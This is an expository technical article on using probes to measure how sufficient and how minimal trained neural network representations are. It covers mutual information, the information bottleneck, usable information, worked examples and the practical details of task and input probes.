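# Probe Measures of Sufficiency and Minimality in Trained Neural Networks

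## Sufficiency, minimality and why probes are used to measure them

Sufficiency and minimality are properties that a neural network's internal encoding of its input can have. An encoding is sufficient for a task if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the answer, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Statisticians developed both ideas for summaries of data long before anyone applied them to neural networks, and both have exact definitions in information theory. Those definitions are of little direct use for most trained networks, because the quantity they rely on is infinite, constant, or impractical to estimate. Researchers therefore freeze the network and train a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to predict something from the network's internal activity. They use the probe's error as a substitute measurement.

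### Layers, entropy and mutual information

A feedforward network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations.

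X is the input, T is the representation (the activations of one hidden layer), and Y is the task variable (the quantity to be predicted, such as the kind of animal in a photograph). All three are random variables because inputs are drawn at random. In an ordinary network, T is a deterministic function of X, so the same input always produces the same activations.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

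H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely classes have log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once T is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

Mutual information is symmetric, so T contains as much information about Y as Y does about T. Two other properties listed in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) matter here. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and it does not change under a one-to-one recoding of either variable. Scrambling T by a reversible rule therefore leaves I(T;Y) the same, however hard the rule is to undo, because the definition does not account for the computation needed to extract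 the information.

Processing cannot add mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality, and Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied it to networks. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so the layers form a chain Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → …, in which every variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate neighbour. It follows that

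I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Once a layer has lost information about Y, no later layer can recover it. The same is true of information about the input, so I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂), and so on down the network.

### From sufficient statistics to the information bottleneck

The data-processing inequality sets a ceiling, since no representation can carry more information about Y than the input does. A representation is sufficient if it reaches the ceiling:

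I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

Sufficiency alone is too easy to meet, because the input itself is always sufficient, and so is any reversible recoding of it. Minimality rules these cases out by requiring the smallest I(X;T) among all sufficient representations. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) presents this as two optimisations in sequence. The first finds the representations with the largest I(T;Y), and the second picks the ones among them with the smallest I(X;T).

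A sufficient representation T must carry at least I(X;Y) bits about the input, because the data-processing inequality gives I(X;T) ≥ I(T;Y) and sufficiency means I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). When the input determines Y, T = Y reaches this minimum, which equals H(Y). For ten equally common classes, that is 3.32 bits, a tiny part of what a photograph contains. When the input leaves Y uncertain, a minimal sufficient representation is the whole probability distribution of Y given the input, which can require more than I(X;Y) bits.

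Sufficiency and minimality come from the theory of sufficient statistics, which Ronald Fisher began in the early 1920s. If someone tosses a coin a hundred times to learn how biased it is, the full record of tosses is a sufficient statistic. So is the number of heads, because the order of the tosses is irrelevant to the bias. The number of heads is also minimal, because it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy define a function of the data X as sufficient for Y if, once its value is known, X provides no further information about Y, and as minimal if it is also a function of every other sufficient statistic. They explain that this definition is too strict for most purposes because, outside a well-behaved group of distributions called the exponential families, the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the size of the sample, so exact sufficiency allows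 little compression.

The information bottleneck relaxes the requirement. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the question of what makes part of a signal relevant. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. Whether it is a good compression depends on what the listener wants, because it is useless for telling who is speaking. Their answer was to let a second variable, Y, settle what counts as relevant, and to choose the T that minimises

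I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets how many bits about X one bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 the best code sends every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit it becomes arbitrarily detailed. Values in between produce approximate minimal sufficient statistics, which lose some information about Y in exchange for a shorter description of X. T may also be a random function of X, although the classical definition does not allow this.

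Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that the hidden layers of a deep network should approximate this ideal, each discarding the information in its input that is irrelevant to Y and keeping the rest. They argued that a network needs this compression to do well on inputs outside its training data. Dubois and colleagues cite invertible networks as a counterexample, because they also perform well on new data even though their layers are designed to lose no information about the input. So minimality may or may not help a network, and researchers need a way to measure it to find out.

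### Why I(X;T) fails as a measure of a trained network

Suppose a layer computes T = wX, where X is uniform between 0 and 1 and w is any nonzero number. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses the general definition of mutual information for continuous variables, which is the supremum of the mutual information between cells over all ways of dividing each variable's range into finitely many cells. If X is divided into 2ᵏ equal intervals and T into the matching ones, the cell of T identifies the cell of X, which gives k bits. Since k can be arbitrarily large, I(X;T) is infinite. This is true even for w = 0.000001, although a little noise would then destroy nearly all the information. A real number has unlimited digits, so a deterministic map can store the input in digits that no later computation will use.

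Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is also infinite at every hidden layer of real networks for almost every choice of weights, even in layers with fewer units than the input has dimensions. Their theorem requires an input distribution with a continuous part and an activation function that is either smooth and strictly increasing or bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances beyond fixed factors. Tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU (a ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative numbers) qualify. The plain ReLU does not, because it can send whole regions of input to the same value, and I(X;T) can then be finite.

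Treating the input as discrete, for example as a random draw from a dataset of n examples, makes I(X;T) finite, because it cannot exceed H(X) = log₂ n. But if the layer sends different examples to different activations, as layers with strictly increasing activation functions do for almost all weights, I(X;T) is exactly log₂ n whatever the network has learned. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that in one much-studied small network with 4,096 possible inputs, the true value is H(X), which is 12 bits, at every stage of training. Amjad and Geiger add that in the discrete case the value can change only when two inputs start or stop sharing the same activations. It therefore changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else.

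Sufficiency is no more informative under these conditions. If the map from X to T is one-to-one on the data, then I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and every layer is sufficient, even in an untrained network with random weights. By the exact definition of minimality, no layer of such a network is minimal for any ordinary classification task. Training changes neither result.

Adding noise to the activations removes the degeneracy because it destroys their fine digits. I(X;T) then becomes finite and depends on the weights. Goldfeld and colleagues used Gaussian noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their network with a small amount of noise made 51 errors on average, compared with 50 for the ordinary network. But I(X;T) also depends on how much noise the experimenter chose, and it is still hard to estimate because the number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially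 with the number of units in the layer. In one of their experiments, the theoretical guarantee required four billion samples, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference.

Earlier work sorted a layer's activations into bins and computed mutual information from the bin counts. The information plane, a plot of each layer's estimated I(X;T) against its estimated I(T;Y) over training, was built on such estimates. Binning has not scaled to large layers, and the last hidden layer of an ordinary image classifier can have 512 units, as in the network studied in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020). Amjad and Geiger also object that when the true mutual information is infinite, an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

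Even a perfect estimator of mutual information would not measure how easily the class can be decoded from a representation. One-to-one recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, so it can be the same for a representation in which a simple threshold separates two classes and for one in which the classes alternate along a line and only a complex rule separates them. Amjad and Geiger construct such pairs. The difference matters a great deal for a network because the few layers that follow must decode whatever a layer encodes.

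### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) begin *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message has high Shannon mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. They propose measuring information relative to a stated class of decoders, V, and call this quantity V-information.

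A decoder q takes the representation and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. If it gave probability q to the value that actually occurred, its log loss is log₂(1/q): nothing for a correct and certain prediction, 1 bit for a prediction of one half, and more for a confident mistake. Usable information is the entropy of Y minus the lowest expected log loss that any decoder in the class can achieve:

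I_V(T→Y) = H(Y) − inf over q in V of E[log₂ (1/q(Y|T))].

The symbol inf denotes the greatest lower bound, which decoders may approach without reaching. V might contain all networks with one hidden layer of a given size, or all logistic regressions, which pass a weighted sum of the activations through a sigmoid to get a probability. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

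For any smaller class, usable information is a lower bound on mutual information. The proof, which Kleinman and colleagues give, takes one line of algebra. Write p(y|t) for the true distribution of Y given the representation. The expected log loss of any decoder q then splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(Y|T) + average of KL(p(y|t) ‖ q(y|t)).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So no decoder's expected loss can fall below H(Y|T), and subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives at most H(Y) − H(Y|T) = I(T;Y). The result falls short of I(T;Y) by the divergence that remains for the best decoders in the class.

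This bound depends on the choice of first term. Xu and colleagues use the lowest loss that the decoder class can achieve without input, which equals H(Y) only if the class can output the true overall distribution of Y. Suppose that Y is a fair coin, that T = Y, and that every decoder in the class must give heads a probability of either 0.001 or 0.999. The lowest average loss is about 5 bits without input and almost zero with T as input, so their formula gives T about 5 bits of information about Y, even though H(Y) is only 1 bit. Dubois and colleagues and Kleinman and colleagues use H(Y) as the first term, as in the formula above. The two versions agree for practical classifiers, which can match the overall class frequencies.

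Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when data is processed, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. For example, decrypting a message makes it more useful to someone who cannot break codes. This property suits neural networks, whose later layers often make the answer easier to read than it was in the raw input. But because a layer can hold more usable information about Y than X does, equality with the input is no longer the right test of sufficiency. Dubois and colleagues instead call a representation V-sufficient if no other representation gives the class more usable information about Y.

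Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Probing does this by training a decoder on the activations for one set of inputs, measuring its log loss on another set, and subtracting that loss from H(Y). Xu and colleagues prove that when the decoder class has limited complexity and its losses are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. If training misses the best decoder in the class, the measured value falls below the usable information, which is itself at most the mutual information.

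Apart from chance variation in the test set, all of these errors make probes underestimate information, which affects sufficiency and minimality differently. A probe that predicts Y well shows that T contains information about Y, but a probe that fails to reconstruct X shows only that decoders of its kind cannot do so. In a network with one-to-one layers, T still contains all the information about X. Kleinman and colleagues note that usable information approaches mutual information as decoders grow more powerful. For I(X;T), that limit is infinite or constant, so a probe measure of minimality is informative only if the decoder class is restricted. Researchers disagree about which restriction to choose.

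Some researchers see the restriction as an advantage. Dubois and colleagues call usable information the correct criterion in its own right, whereas others had treated it as a rough estimate of mutual information. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) takes a similar view and fits linear and nonlinear probes to trained networks, on the grounds that probes reveal which information later neurons could use efficiently. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses restricted decoders to reconstruct each layer's input from its output, and describes the result as closer to V-information than to Shannon information.

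### An example with two bits

A 2-bit example shows the difference between the two kinds of information. Let X consist of two independent fair bits, A and B, and let the task be to report A, so Y = A. Then H(X) = 2 bits and H(Y) = I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Three possible representations are T = A, T = (A, B) and T = (A xor B, B), where A xor B is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

| Representation T | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) | Usable information about Y, logistic regression | Usable information about Y, small nonlinear probe |
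|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (A, B) | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (A xor B, B) | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

All three are sufficient by Shannon's measure, but only T = A is minimal. Shannon's measure does not distinguish (A, B) from (A xor B, B), because each is a reversible recoding of the other.

A logistic-regression probe does distinguish them. Call the two entries of the last representation t₁ and t₂. Y is 0 at (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 at (1,0) and (0,1). No straight line separates these pairs, and Tishby and Zaslavsky note that a single neuron can usually classify only what a line or plane separates. The probe does best by ignoring its input. With all weights at zero, it predicts one half everywhere and has a log loss of 1 bit. The errors at the two points where t₁ = 1 are then +½ and −½, which cancel. The errors also cancel over the two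 points where t₂ = 1 and over all four points. The slope of the loss is therefore zero in every direction, and because the logistic-regression loss is convex, this is its minimum. Usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A probe with two hidden ReLU units can recover A. One unit computes ReLU(t₁ − t₂) and the other computes ReLU(t₂ − t₁). Their sum is 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they agree, so it equals A. An output unit with a large enough weight on this sum brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for this class of probes is 1 bit. Adding the same two units to the network as an extra layer would raise the usable information for logistic regression from 0 bits to 1, while I(T;Y) would remain 1 bit.

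The choice of probe class also affects measured minimality. Suppose an input probe is trained to reconstruct X with a separate logistic regression for each bit. It recovers only A from T = A and only B from T = (A xor B, B), which is 1 bit in each case. The two representations therefore look equally compressed under this probe, although the second holds the entire input. A nonlinear probe recovers both bits from (A xor B, B) and still only one from A.

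## Measuring sufficiency by decoding the task variable

A task probe predicts the task variable Y from the representation T. Comparing its loss with the best loss achievable from the input X shows how close T comes to being sufficient. Before training the probe, a researcher has to decide what T should be sufficient for, because naming the task does not specify this. For example, a network that processes chest X-rays may only have to predict whether disease is more likely than not, or it may have to output the probability of disease, which requires more information about the X-ray.

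### How the loss defines sufficiency

In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) uses the loss function, the rule that scores predictions, to derive what T must keep. Suppose that Y is 0 or 1, and that the probability of Y = 1 is 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. Zero-one loss counts only whether the predicted class is right. The best prediction is 1 for both inputs, so T can merge them without increasing the loss. Under log loss, the best prediction is the probability itself. If T merges the two inputs, every decoder must give both the same probability, and the average loss goes up.

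A prediction is optimal for an input if no other prediction has a lower expected loss given that input. Sevetlidis defines T as Bayes-sufficient if some function of T alone produces an optimal prediction for every input outside a set of probability zero. When each input has only one optimal prediction, Sevetlidis groups inputs by that prediction and calls the resulting partition the Bayes quotient. A sufficient T distinguishes inputs from different groups, and a minimal sufficient T records only the group. Sufficiency is easier to achieve when some inputs have several optimal predictions. If predictions a and b are both optimal for one input and only a is optimal for another, T can merge the two inputs, because a decoder can predict a for both.

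| Loss | What it scores | What a sufficient T must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | Whether the predicted class is right | The most probable class given X |
| Squared | The squared distance between the prediction and Y | The mean of Y given X |
| Brier, two classes | The squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, 0 or 1 | The probability that Y = 1 given X |
| Log loss, finitely many classes | The logarithm of one over the probability given to the true class | The probability of every class given X |
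| Any strictly proper scoring rule | A predicted distribution, with the best expected score only for the true one | The whole distribution of Y given X |

For squared loss, the expected loss of predicting a is (a − E[Y|X])² plus the variance of Y given X. The variance does not depend on a, so the conditional mean E[Y|X] is optimal. For log loss, only the true distribution of Y given X is optimal, because any other prediction adds a positive Kullback–Leibler divergence to the expected loss.

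Shannon's version of sufficiency, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), matches the log-loss entry because it holds exactly when Y has the same distribution given T as given X. A classifier needs less than this if only its accuracy counts. Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*, give a weaker condition, I(Ŷ;Y|T) = 0, where Ŷ is the best guess of the class that anyone could make from X. The condition means that once T is known, Ŷ gives no further information about Y. They prove that a representation meeting it allows the lowest possible error rate. The condition is also necessary when the best guess is unique for almost every input.

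If the input determines Y, the most probable class has probability 1, so knowing that class is equivalent to knowing the full distribution. The choice of loss therefore matters only for tasks where the input leaves Y uncertain, such as predicting whether a patient will recover.

### An example in which accuracy hides lost information

Sevetlidis illustrates the difference with an example small enough to calculate exactly. A variable S is −1 or +1. A second variable, called L (for level) here and T in Sevetlidis, takes the values 1 to 5. The two are independent, and all their values are equally likely. When S = +1, the probability of Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on L. When S = −1, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. So S determines which class is more likely, and L determines by how much. A third variable, U, has seven values and is independent of S, L and Y.

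If T = S, the best prediction for S = +1 is the average of the five probabilities, 0.75. Its expected log loss is 0.75 ln(1/0.75) + 0.25 ln(1/0.25) = 0.5623 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By symmetry, the loss is the same for S = −1. If T = (S, L), a decoder can predict each probability exactly, and the expected loss is 0.5038 nats, the average of the five entropies (0.688, 0.647, 0.562, 0.423 and 0.199). Y is 0 or 1 equally often, so H(Y) = ln 2 = 0.6931 nats, or 1 bit. Subtracting each loss from H(Y) and dividing by 0.6931 gives the usable information in bits.

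| Representation | Distinct values | Best accuracy | Lowest log loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 75% | 0.5623 nats | 0.19 bits |
| (S, L) | 10 | 75% | 0.5038 nats | 0.27 bits |
| (S, L, U) | 70 | 75% | 0.5038 nats | 0.27 bits |

Dropping L loses 0.084 bits, almost a third of the input's information about Y, but does not change accuracy. A probe scored by accuracy would therefore rate S and (S, L) as equal. That rating is right if the network only has to name the class, and S also meets the condition of Silva and colleagues, because the best guess is a function of S. The rating is wrong if the network has to report its confidence, because a decoder of S cannot distinguish a near-certain case from one close to a coin toss.

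Looking for task information one variable at a time can also miss some of it, as happens with L. Averaged over S, the probability of Y = 1 is 0.5 at every level of L, so L alone carries no information about Y and adds its 0.084 bits only in combination with S. A logistic regression that takes S and L as two numeric inputs cannot use L either, because a higher level raises the probability of Y = 1 when S = +1 and lowers it when S = −1.

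Sevetlidis also trained predictors on 10,000 examples of each representation. Their average test losses were 0.5624 nats for S, 0.5043 for (S, L) and 0.5073 for (S, L, U). The last two representations contain the same information about Y, but including U means the predictor has to estimate 70 probabilities instead of 10 from the same data. Estimating k probabilities from n examples adds an expected loss of approximately k/2n nats, which is 0.0005 for 10 probabilities and 0.0035 for 70. This agrees with the measured values. Irrelevant content in a representation can therefore make it look slightly less sufficient than it is. Among neural networks that Sevetlidis trained on data of this kind, those trained to predict the probability kept more of L than those trained only to name the class.

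### Training and scoring a task probe

The measurement has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, run it on a set of inputs, and record the activations t and the task variable y for each.
2. Split the recorded pairs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Train the probe to minimise log loss on the training set, and use the validation set to choose its settings and to decide when to stop.
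4. Compute the average log loss on the test set and subtract it from H(Y).

With n test examples and a probe that gives probability q(y|t) to the value y, the score is

usable information ≈ H(Y) − (1/n) Σ log₂ (1/q(yᵢ|tᵢ)).

Most software reports the average log loss in nats, under the name "cross-entropy". Kleinman and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe and knew H(Y) exactly because their classes were equally common. When some classes are more common than others, a researcher can calculate H(Y) from the class frequencies.

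Usable information is defined for one data distribution, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes the probe's training and test examples come from the same distribution. Training the probe on the network's own training inputs can break this assumption. A network that has partly memorised those inputs may separate their classes more cleanly than those of new inputs, and the probe then learns a rule that fits only the memorised cases. Inputs that the network has never processed are safer for all three sets.

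Related examples also have to go in the same set when the data is split into training and test sets. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, probed models that generate human movement from text prompts such as "a person jumps forward", and drew several movements from each of 250 prompts. Ghorbani kept all movements from a prompt in the same set, because otherwise a probe could have scored well by identifying the prompt and predicting what usually follows it.

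The score is an average, and single examples vary widely around it. Each example contributes log₂ q(y|t) − log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the overall frequency of its class. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that this can be negative, and in Sevetlidis's example it often is, even for a perfect probe. When the probe correctly gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.95, the other outcome still occurs one time in twenty. The loss is then log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits, against 1 bit for a probe without input, so the example contributes −3.32 bits. A negative average over the whole test set, however, means that the probe does worse than a constant prediction, usually because it has overfitted. The average over a subgroup is not the usable information for that subgroup, because the probe learned from the whole population. Measuring the usable information for one hospital's patients, for example, requires a probe trained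 on those patients.

When Y is continuous and the loss is squared error, the usual score is R², the share of Y's variance that the probe explains. Xu and colleagues show that R² is a case of usable information for a suitable class of decoders. Ghorbani converts R² to bits for probes that predict a normal distribution whose mean depends on T and whose variance is a single fitted number. For these probes, usable information measured against the best constant prediction is ½ log₂ (1/(1 − R²)), so an R² of 0.84 is about 1.3 bits.

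### When to decode a whole posterior

The posterior distribution is the probability of each value of Y given the input, and a label is a single draw from it. A probe trained on labels with log loss already learns to predict probabilities, but it has to infer them from many individual outcomes. If the researcher knows the posterior, the probe can use it as its target instead. The average loss then splits into

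H(Y|X) + average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|t)).

The first term does not depend on the probe, so the divergence alone measures the shortfall. For the best unrestricted decoder, the divergence equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), which is zero exactly when T is sufficient. In the example above, it is 0.084 bits for T = S and zero for T = (S, L). A researcher who decodes the posterior therefore does not need a separate estimate of I(X;Y), and the scores are less noisy because they do not depend on which outcomes occurred.

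Probing T for the whole posterior over Y is possible mainly in simulated tasks, where the experimenter wrote the rule that generates the data. It is worth doing when the claim being tested is about uncertainty. Suppose that two inputs both give Y a mean of 10, but with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A probe trained with squared loss should predict 10 for both, so its score doesn't show whether T distinguishes them. A probe that predicts the whole distribution can show this. *When sufficiency is insufficient* looks for codes of whole posteriors in networks that combine several noisy cues. For a network that only has to name a class, a posterior probe is too strict, because it may detect a loss of information that never affects the network's answers.

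### Setting a ceiling when I(X;Y) is unknown

With natural data, nobody knows the posterior or I(X;Y). Kleinman and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to predict which of 20 broader groups each photograph belonged to. H(Y) is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and their probe found about 3.5 bits in the last layer. The other 0.8 bits may be missing from the photographs, the network may have discarded them, or the layer may contain them in a form that the probe could not decode. Separating the first explanation from the other two requires an estimate of I(X;Y), which is the upper limit on the probe's score.

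*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a probe's score can mislead unless it is compared with the best achievable score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study came with an estimated effect and the variance due to its sample size, but the network had to infer how much the true effect differed between studies. The best way to combine the studies gives each a weight that depends on this hidden variation, and Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight. The probe reached an R² of 0.64 on data like the training data, but only 0.40 on data in which sampling noise dominated. The noisier data were less informative, and Garg calculated that the best R² any decoder of the full input could achieve fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg also calculated a floor, the R² available from the sampling variances alone, which rose from 0.01 to 0.09.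 As a share of the distance from this floor to the ceiling set by the best decoder, the probe's score went from 78% to 82%. The network therefore extracted about the same share of the available information as before, although the lower R² alone would suggest that its representation had deteriorated.

Researchers cannot calculate the ceiling exactly for most tasks, so they use a substitute. The simplest is H(Y), which is exact only if the input determines the answer. Otherwise, the ceiling is too high and T looks less sufficient than it is. Garg accepts this error for several published probes whose true ceiling cannot be calculated, because it can only make their scores look worse.

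Another option is to train a strong decoder on the raw input and use its test score as the ceiling. This assumes that the decoder finds all the information in X about Y. If it misses any, the ceiling is too low and the representation looks more sufficient than it is, as Garg warns. If the input contains 0.50 bits about Y and a layer yields 0.30, the layer has 60% of the total, but a raw-input decoder that finds only 0.35 bits would raise this to 86%. The decoder should also be much more powerful than the task probe. Logistic regression usually does far worse on pixels than on a deep layer, so using its pixel score as the ceiling could give scores well above 100%.

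The network's own output loss gives an estimate of I(T;Y) without training a probe. The layers after T act as a decoder of T, so H(Y) minus the network's expected loss is a lower bound on I(T;Y) at every layer. If a probe's estimate is lower than this bound, the probe has missed information that the layer contains. Using the bound as the ceiling for judging sufficiency assumes that the network makes perfect use of its input. If an early layer destroys information about Y, the output loss and the probe losses at later layers all get worse together, so those layers still look sufficient.

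Many networks also output probabilities that are too confident or too cautious, which raises their log loss and lowers this ceiling. Recalibration adjusts the outputs so that, of all cases given a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out to be true. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, explain that this is not enough, because a predictor that gives every case the overall frequency of the class is perfectly calibrated but ignores the input. In a less extreme case from Sevetlidis's example, a predictor that outputs 0.75 when S = +1 and 0.25 when S = −1 is perfectly calibrated but still falls 0.084 bits short of the true ceiling.

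Repeated human judgements offer a ceiling that does not depend on any network. If fifty people label the same photograph, the proportions of their answers estimate the posterior for that photograph, provided that they worked from the same input as the network and followed the same process that produced the original labels. CIFAR-10H, which has 47 to 63 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, violates this assumption. Ushio and colleagues report that the lowest possible error rate estimated from these labels is higher than an existing image classifier's error rate, probably because the people labelled shrunken images, whereas the original labels look as if they were assigned at full size. Averaging a limited number of labels also makes inputs look less ambiguous than they are, but Ushio and colleagues prove that this lowers the estimated error rate by less than 0.3 percentage points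 for a two-class version of the dataset with about fifty labels per image.

A researcher can also test sufficiency without a ceiling. If T is sufficient, then I(X;Y|T) = 0, so adding X to T should not improve the prediction of Y. To test this, the researcher trains one probe on T and another on T and X together, then compares their losses. If the second probe has a lower loss, T has either lost information about Y or holds it in a form that the first probe cannot use. If the loss is no lower, the evidence for sufficiency is weaker, because the second probe may have failed to decode X.

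Ghorbani made this type of comparison inside the movement generators. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually, estimating the finished movement at each step. Ghorbani tested whether adding a hidden layer to this estimate improves predictions about the finished movement. A probe with both inputs can do worse than a probe with one, because a larger input is harder to fit, so Ghorbani let the larger probe use the estimate alone whenever that did better on validation data. Adding the layer raised the score by at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the body was off the ground. For the rate at which a jumping body falls, it raised R² by about 0.08 a fifth of the way through the process in one family of models, and the gain shrank in later steps.

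### Why usable information can rise with depth

I(X;Y) limits the score of every layer, but a deeper layer can come closer to the limit than a shallower one. Suppose that one layer has activations T₁ and the next computes T₂ = f(T₁). A probe v applied to T₂ predicts v(f(t₁)), so it is also a decoder of T₁, one that applies f first. Therefore

I_V(T₂→Y) = I_{V∘f}(T₁→Y),

where V∘f is the set of decoders that apply f and then a member of V. Mutual information allows every possible decoder, including all those that begin with f, so moving to T₂ adds no new ones and I(T₂;Y) cannot exceed I(T₁;Y). A restricted class may not contain the decoders that begin with f. The network then does part of the probe's work, and usable information can rise.

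Whether usable information can rise depends on f as well as on V. If f only multiplies by a matrix and adds constants, a logistic regression gains nothing from it, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A nonlinear activation function makes an increase possible, as in the 2-bit example, where two ReLU units raised usable information from 0 bits to 1. A classifier's output layer is itself a logistic regression on the last hidden layer's activations, or its extension to several classes. Usable information in that layer for such probes is therefore at least H(Y) minus the network's expected log loss, and training with log loss directly raises this lower bound.

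Kleinman and colleagues observed the rise in networks trained on a task from neuroscience. The network receives a description of a checkerboard and several coloured targets, and must output the direction of the target that matches the board's most common colour. With ten colours and ten directions, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. In a trained network with four hidden layers, deeper layers had more usable information about the correct direction. The first layer must have had at least as much mutual information with the direction as the last, so the later layers had made existing information easier to decode.

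A single fixed operation can greatly improve a linear probe's accuracy. In earlier work, a linear probe on the compressed code that the video generator Wan 2.1 works on did no better than chance at predicting whether a video was physically plausible. Ghorbani gave a linear probe only the size of the change in each part of the code from one frame to the next, and the probe picked the plausible video from a pair 78% of the time. The operation has no trained weights and uses only the code, so it cannot have added any mutual information.

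*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to training data. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules and a short learning algorithm, without human games. A deterministic computation of this kind creates no information by Shannon's measure, yet an observer with limited computing power gains a great deal from the result. The paper proposes a separate measure, epiplexity, for the structure that such an observer can learn from data.

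Whether a variable becomes easier or harder to decode from one stage of a network to the next can depend on the probe. A fifth of the way through the process, Ghorbani predicted how well balanced the finished movement would be. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.84 from the best hidden layer but only 0.72 from the model's own estimate of the movement, which suggests that the model had lost information on the way to its output. With more data, and with linear and nonlinear probes tuned in the same way for both, the layer gave 0.86 and the estimate 0.89. The model computes the estimate from its layers and the noisy movement, so the estimate cannot contain more information about balance than they do, but the tuned probes could decode balance from it slightly better than from the layer.

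## Measuring minimality by reconstructing the input

An input probe predicts X from T. If a powerful probe reconstructs the input badly, the layer has either discarded much of it or stored it in a form that the probe cannot decode. Researchers use the reconstruction error as a proxy for minimality.

A task probe cannot measure minimality, because a layer that copies X is also sufficient. Kalburge and Lengyel argue in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that testing for particular irrelevant properties can never cover all of them. Reconstructing X tests for everything at once, but the score depends on how the loss weights different parts of the input.

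### Training an input probe

The procedure is the same as for a task probe, except that the researcher trains the decoder g to estimate the input x from the activations t.

For images and other continuous inputs, the usual loss is squared error. If the input consists of d numbers, the total squared error is D = E[‖X − g(T)‖²], the expected sum of the squared errors in all d entries. A probe that always outputs the average input has an error equal to the total variance of X, so a score that does not depend on the units is

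R² = 1 − D / (total variance of X).

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average input. A minimal representation usually has an R² above 0, because the class alone gives some information about the input. If photographs of ships are bluer than other photographs, a probe that receives only the label "ship" can predict that the image is bluer than average.

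Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) explain in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* that the reconstruction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the inputs that could have produced t, weighted by their probability. Details that vary among those inputs therefore come out blurred, while shared details stay sharp.

Squared error suits inputs whose noise is about equally large everywhere. Counts do not behave like this. If the number of times a neuron fires follows a Poisson distribution, its variance equals its mean, so a neuron that fires 100 times on average typically varies by about 10, and one that fires once on average varies by about 1. Suppose that a probe predicts 100 and the count is 105, or that it predicts 1 and the count is 6. The squared error is 25 in both cases, although the second miss is far worse. The Poisson loss for a predicted mean λ and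 a count x is

λ − x ln λ + ln x!.

In the first case, this loss is 0.12 nats higher than it would be if the prediction equaled the count, and in the second it is 5.75 nats higher.

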